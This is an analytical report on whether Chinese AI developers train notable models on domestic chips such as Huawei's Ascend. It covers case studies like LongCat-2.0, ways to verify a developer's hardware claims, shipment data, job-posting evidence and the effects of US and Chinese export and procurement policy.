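*SLAI T-Rex* describes further training of a finished model that DeepSeek had released. The training updated all 1.6 trillion parameters and taught the model to turn practical problems, such as scheduling and transport, into mathematical ones that software can solve. The model's average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

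Much of the paper is about making the chips work efficiently. At first, communication between chips took up 52% of the measured device time. The team changed how it divided the model across the cluster, overlapped communication with computation and rewrote the slowest pieces of low-level code. MFU rose from 11.67% to 34.22%.

This shows that Ascend clusters can train a model of V4's size reasonably efficiently, but it does not make V4 a domestic-only model. DeepSeek had already pre-trained V4 on hardware it has not named, and the Shenzhen version is a separate model derived from it. In the paper, "continued pre-training" means training an already trained model on more text from a specialised field, which takes far less computation than the original pre-training.

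### Has a top Chinese model been pre-trained on domestic chips?

On 17 June 2026, the South China Morning Post reported Shen's judgement that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 thirteen days later. Shen's judgement no longer holds if LongCat-2.0 counts as a top model.

LongCat-2.0 qualifies by size, since it has as many parameters as V4-Pro. Whether it qualifies by performance is more debatable. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On third-party benchmarks cited by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, it scored close to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well below the leading systems. xyzlabs reports that developers rank it behind Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for coding.

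The later releases do not change this much. China Telecom had published no benchmark scores for Xing4.1-Preview when it released the weights, and the Seed-OSS statement covers a series of open models that ByteDance itself treats as a way to gain experience for larger runs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training. Shen's judgement was therefore still defensible in December 2026 if limited to the very best Chinese models.

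However, a model can be notable without being one of the best, and LongCat-2.0 probably qualifies on training cost alone. Its training took an estimated 1.7 million chip-days, or about 40 million chip-hours, which would cost about $20 million even at an assumed price of 50 cents an hour. That exceeds Epoch AI's threshold unless another model has cost more than $2 billion to train. If Meituan's account is true, LongCat-2.0 should therefore count as a notable model trained on domestic chips.

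### Why developers name some chips and not others

Some of the reasons for advertising domestic chips are documented. Ding and Xiao found Chinese companies proudly advertising them before 2023, and Shen attributes the recent experiments with domestic training to American export controls and Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. The Shenzhen post shows that local government also takes part in the publicity. Such claims plausibly help a company win official favour, state customers or access to scarce chips, though this is an inference.

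The risk of American sanctions, which Blablová and Rahman describe, also gives developers reason to be cautious and may explain why Meituan advertised "domestic" hardware without naming Huawei. Meituan has given no reason, and a confidentiality agreement with its supplier would explain the omission just as well.

Silence about Nvidia is harder to interpret. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier Meituan model, names Nvidia's H800 for inference but refers to the training hardware only as accelerators. A Chinese developer might avoid naming Nvidia because the chips were restricted, because it is embarrassed to depend on an American supplier, or because it treats its computing resources as a trade secret. No developer in the table has publicly given any of these reasons.

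Domestic-only models are probably still rarer among models whose developers haven't disclosed their training chips than among those whose developers have. A company worried about sanctions can advertise its use of domestic chips without naming the supplier, as Meituan did. But this inference may not hold for Seed-OSS. If ByteDance's statement covers the 2025 version, at least one model with undisclosed hardware was trained on Chinese chips.

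### What would verify a claim

A developer could make its claim much easier to check by publishing five details of the same run: training compute, the chip's model, the number of chips, the start and end dates, and the average MFU. Compute should equal the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the MFU and the productive time. A developer could invent numbers that satisfy this equation, but they would also have to be consistent with what is known about the supply of that chip.

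Logs are stronger evidence. A complete set would record the time of each training step, the model's error at that step, which machines were in use, and every failure and restart. An auditor could compare the logs with the data centre's electricity use and the cluster operator's own records, which would be harder for the developer to fake. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom livestreamed its training system for three days in late November 2026, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards. Viewers could see that a large cluster was busy, but three days of status data cannot document a whole pre-training run.

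Meituan's training could be tested more directly because it used deterministic operations, which give identical results each time the same calculation runs on the same system. Meituan could give an auditor a saved copy of the model from partway through training, along with the next batch of data. If the auditor repeated that part of the training on Ascend chips and the result matched Meituan's next saved copy bit for bit, that would be strong evidence that Meituan had used the same hardware, because different makes of chip usually round and add numbers in slightly different ways.

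The auditor would need samples from every stage, including the first steps. Otherwise a developer could start from a model trained on Nvidia chips, continue on Ascend, and pass every later check.

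## What chip supply, hiring and export controls indicate

When a developer doesn't say which chips it used, the evidence is indirect: how many chips reach China, which skills the labs hire for, and which chips the American and Chinese governments let the labs buy. China probably now has enough domestic chips to train many notable models, but most of those chips seem to be used for other work.

### Chip shipments in China

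Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million GPUs to China. Huawei's chips were therefore about 17% of the combined total. This share excludes chips from other Chinese makers and the tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips that smugglers probably brought in.

Later figures come from IDC, a market research firm whose reports Reuters has seen. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) gives shipments for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives them for the first half of 2026.

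| | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| All Chinese makers | 1.65 million (41%) | Total not given; at least 47% |
| Huawei alone | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| Whole market | About 4 million | About 2 million (implied) |

The 47% for 2026 is the combined share of the five Chinese makers that TechNode names. Another 19% of the market belongs to six smaller Chinese suppliers and to foreign makers such as AMD, so the total Chinese share could be anywhere from 47% to 66%. Li reported in July that domestic chips had passed half of the market, which fits that range.

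DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure, so DIGITIMES evidently excludes many weaker chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's Chinese business has "dropped to zero", which is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips. Huang may have meant new direct sales, while IDC may also count chips that arrived through other channels. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% share by product.

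### Why Huawei can have 28% of a market and 4% of Nvidia's output

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. This is consistent with IDC's figures because IDC counts chips shipped in China, while Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide sales. The 678,000 chips Nvidia shipped in China in half a year are about 11% of the 5.9 million Epoch AI expects it to sell worldwide in 2026.

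IDC also counts units, while Epoch AI converts them into computing power, measured in Nvidia H100-equivalents. Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips are a quarter of Nvidia's number, but they amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 per chip. Nvidia's chips amount to 23 million, or 3.9 per chip. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the share at 4% for 2026, on the more generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips.

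Inside China, converting units into compute can have the opposite effect. Nvidia's H20 has a commonly quoted peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a fifth of the 910C's 752 trillion. Suppose a country buys 40 Ascend 910Cs and 60 Nvidia chips. The domestic share of units is 40% whichever Nvidia chip it buys, but the share of compute varies widely:

| The 60 Nvidia chips | Domestic share of units | Domestic share of peak compute |
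|---|---|---|
| H20 | 40% | 77% |
| H100 | 40% | 34% |
| B300 | 40% | 17% |

Without knowing which products make up Nvidia's 34%, one can't convert IDC's figures into a share of compute.

### From chips to trained models

The domestic share of chips, whether by number or by compute, doesn't measure the share of models trained on domestic chips, because many chips are never used for training. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts. Another 320,000 are 950DTs, which aren't due until the end of the year. That leaves about 430,000 910Cs as the main new supply for training runs in 2026.

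Labs also train on chips they bought in earlier years. The figures from 2024 to mid-2026 add up to about 3.9 million Nvidia chips and roughly 3 million Chinese ones. These totals are rough because they mix two sources and omit the smaller Chinese makers in 2024, but they also omit every Nvidia chip delivered before 2024. By mid-2026 Nvidia had probably lost its lead in new shipments, but most of the chips in use were probably still Nvidia's.

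On the other hand, training a notable model uses a small part of the chip supply. LongCat-2.0 needed an estimated 1.7 million chip-days. The chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 alone could provide nearly 300 million chip-days a year, so ten runs of that size would use about 6% of their annual capacity. Total supply therefore doesn't rule out that a large share of notable models are trained on domestic chips. A more practical obstacle is that dozens of developers divide the chips among themselves, as Blablová and Rahman point out, and few developers have tens of thousands in one cluster.

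### What job postings reveal

In Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) looked for evidence of chip use in job openings, because labs that keep their hardware secret still have to tell applicants which skills they need. They collected the openings in June 2026 from six companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), ByteDance and Alibaba.

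ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models, using CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, a software library for Nvidia GPUs. Wu and colleagues call this a "smoking gun" that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips for inference. ByteDance's research division, Seed, also advertised for a specialist in mixed hardware, giving priority to people who had optimised inference, training or communication on chips such as Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's. Zhipu said in a job posting that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips.

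From this evidence, Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs commonly use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They make exceptions for post-training large models and for training small ones such as GLM-Image, which they think is 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest model.

The guess that labs prefer domestic chips for inference is plausible, but the quoted job postings only partly support it. The clearest evidence of Nvidia use concerns inference, while the posting that names Ascend mentions training. A posting can show that a company wants a skill, but not how many chips the company has, how it divides them between tasks, or whether "training" means a full pre-training run or an experiment. The company may also be hiring for a cluster it has not yet built.

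The study's six companies do not include Huawei, Meituan, China Telecom or iFlytek, which have all reported training on domestic chips. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 less than a week after the study came out. That one large run is compatible with the study's guess, but a sample that included these four companies might have led to a different one.

A year-on-year rise in the share of training-related job postings that ask for Ascend experience would be evidence of a shift to Ascend chips, even if no lab disclosed its hardware. Wu and colleagues examined postings at only one point in time and did not publish that share.

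### American controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened both sets of controls a year later, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated.

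The next major package, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), appeared on 5 December 2024. It is relevant here mainly because it restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips and supplies it with data.

US chip export policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China also stopped and resumed.

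In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the rules on selling Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China. Officials now judge licence applications case by case, whereas previously their default was to refuse them.

The two latest changes concern Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. On 31 May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still applied. In November, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on renting computing power from data centres in third countries.

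According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A training run the size of LongCat-2.0's would take more than two years on that many chips, at the utilization assumed for that model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule can hardly have affected any model released in 2026.

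### Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips

The Chinese government has also pushed its agencies and companies toward domestic chips. In 2025 it began a new wave of spending on AI infrastructure, and according to Khaleej Times, local governments built many of their computing centres under implicit instructions to "buy Chinese".

Beijing can also restrict the supply of Nvidia chips, and it was partly responsible for the shortage in 2026. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies need approval to import even Nvidia chips that meet American rules. Forkast, a trade news site, writes that American officials approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but that the deals then stalled awaiting clearance in China.

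Purchases made under this pressure may do little to raise the share of notable models trained on domestic chips. A local government can fill a computing centre with Ascend chips to meet a target, but labs still decide whether to train there.

### How the controls affect the share

Restrictions on Nvidia's sales raise domestic chips' share by making Nvidia's chips scarce. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most about 270,000 more. Much of the change in market share therefore came from Nvidia's decline, so a rising domestic share doesn't by itself mean that China is gaining computing power.

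Restrictions on what Chinese chipmakers can buy, however, reduce the supply of domestic chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, which manufactures most of Huawei's chips, gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Blablová and Rahman put its yield below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. Production is also slower. A Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished product, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, while TSMC needs about three for similar technology.

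HBM is an even tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The 910Cs depend on the old stockpile and on smuggled memory, and the 950PRs use slower memory instead of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

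Access to foundries also constrains Huawei's chip supply. In 2024, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, which TSMC has since stopped supplying. Many chips counted as domestic in training records thus contain foreign silicon or memory that Huawei can no longer buy openly.

Chinese labs have kept using Nvidia chips despite export controls. They could legally buy the A800, H800 and H20 at various times, and still own many of them. Smuggling added faster chips. Renting abroad is the hardest source to measure, because a Chinese model trained on Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia counts toward Nvidia's share of Chinese models, but those GPUs don't count as shipments to China. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of foreign cloud use in the job postings and found none, but this is weak evidence of how common it is.

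### The cost of leaving CUDA

Even a lab with plenty of Ascend chips has to spend money moving its code from CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Blablová and Rahman say large training runs cost more on Chinese hardware but give no percentage. A single figure would have to combine engineers' time, lower efficiency and the risk of failed runs, all of which vary greatly between labs.

Blablová and Rahman found that the Ascend 910B, at about $16,000, offered as much peak performance per dollar as the H100 did at its original price of $44,000, so chip price is not the main problem. If peak performance costs the same, the extra hardware cost of using Ascend depends on utilization. A lab that achieves 40% utilization on Nvidia chips and 30% on Ascend needs a third more peak computing power for the same run. The extra cost exceeds 50% only if utilization on Ascend is less than two-thirds of that on Nvidia.

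Skilled engineers can reduce the penalty, as the Shenzhen engineers did when they nearly tripled their utilization on the 910C. Much of that work doesn't have to be repeated, because a lab can reuse its code, and other labs can use it too if the lab publishes it.

Newer Huawei chips may make it easier to switch from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, earlier Ascend chips used a programming style incompatible with code written for Nvidia, but the Ascend 950 adds hardware support for the style CUDA is built on. Epoch AI still considers Huawei's CANN software years behind CUDA and finds that Chinese labs choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

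### Have the controls hastened or delayed the shift?

Huang argues that the controls have forced American companies to hand Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion. On this view, labs would have stayed with CUDA if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei would have had fewer demanding customers. According to Epoch AI, such customers could help Huawei by exposing faults in CANN when they train on Ascend. Huawei then fixes the faults, which makes it easier for the next lab to switch.

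The argument that export controls delay the shift to domestic chips is that they limit Huawei's production. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive", and that without them Huawei could have bought better manufacturing and as much HBM as it could afford. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls on similar grounds, but its concern is China's total computing power, which can fall even as the share from domestic chips rises.

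Both arguments can be right, because they concern different controls. Limits on Nvidia's sales increase demand for domestic chips, while limits on chipmaking equipment and memory reduce their supply. Which effect matters more may also depend on whether the share is measured by counting models or by weighting them by compute. A few large training runs use little of Huawei's output, so the number of models trained only on domestic chips probably depends more on whether labs are willing to switch. The share weighted by compute depends more on how many good training chips Huawei can make.

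Release dates can't settle how export controls affected developers' choice of chips. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 about five months after Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 and a year and a half after Washington restricted HBM, but Meituan must have arranged its chips well before the release, and probably before the H200 decision. A developer may also wait months before disclosing a run, as ByteDance may have done with Seed-OSS. The effects of the October 2022 rules on chips and on manufacturing equipment are hard to separate because both took effect on the same day. Beijing's pressure and improvements in Huawei's chips also came in the same years as the controls.

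A better test would compare labs whose access to Nvidia chips changed at different times. The H200 approvals could have allowed this comparison if Beijing had let the chips in. The remote-access rule may allow it in 2027 if some labs lose rented Nvidia capacity and others never depended on it. Labs that lose it could move their training to Ascend, train less, or find other Nvidia chips, but only moving to Ascend would add models trained on domestic chips.
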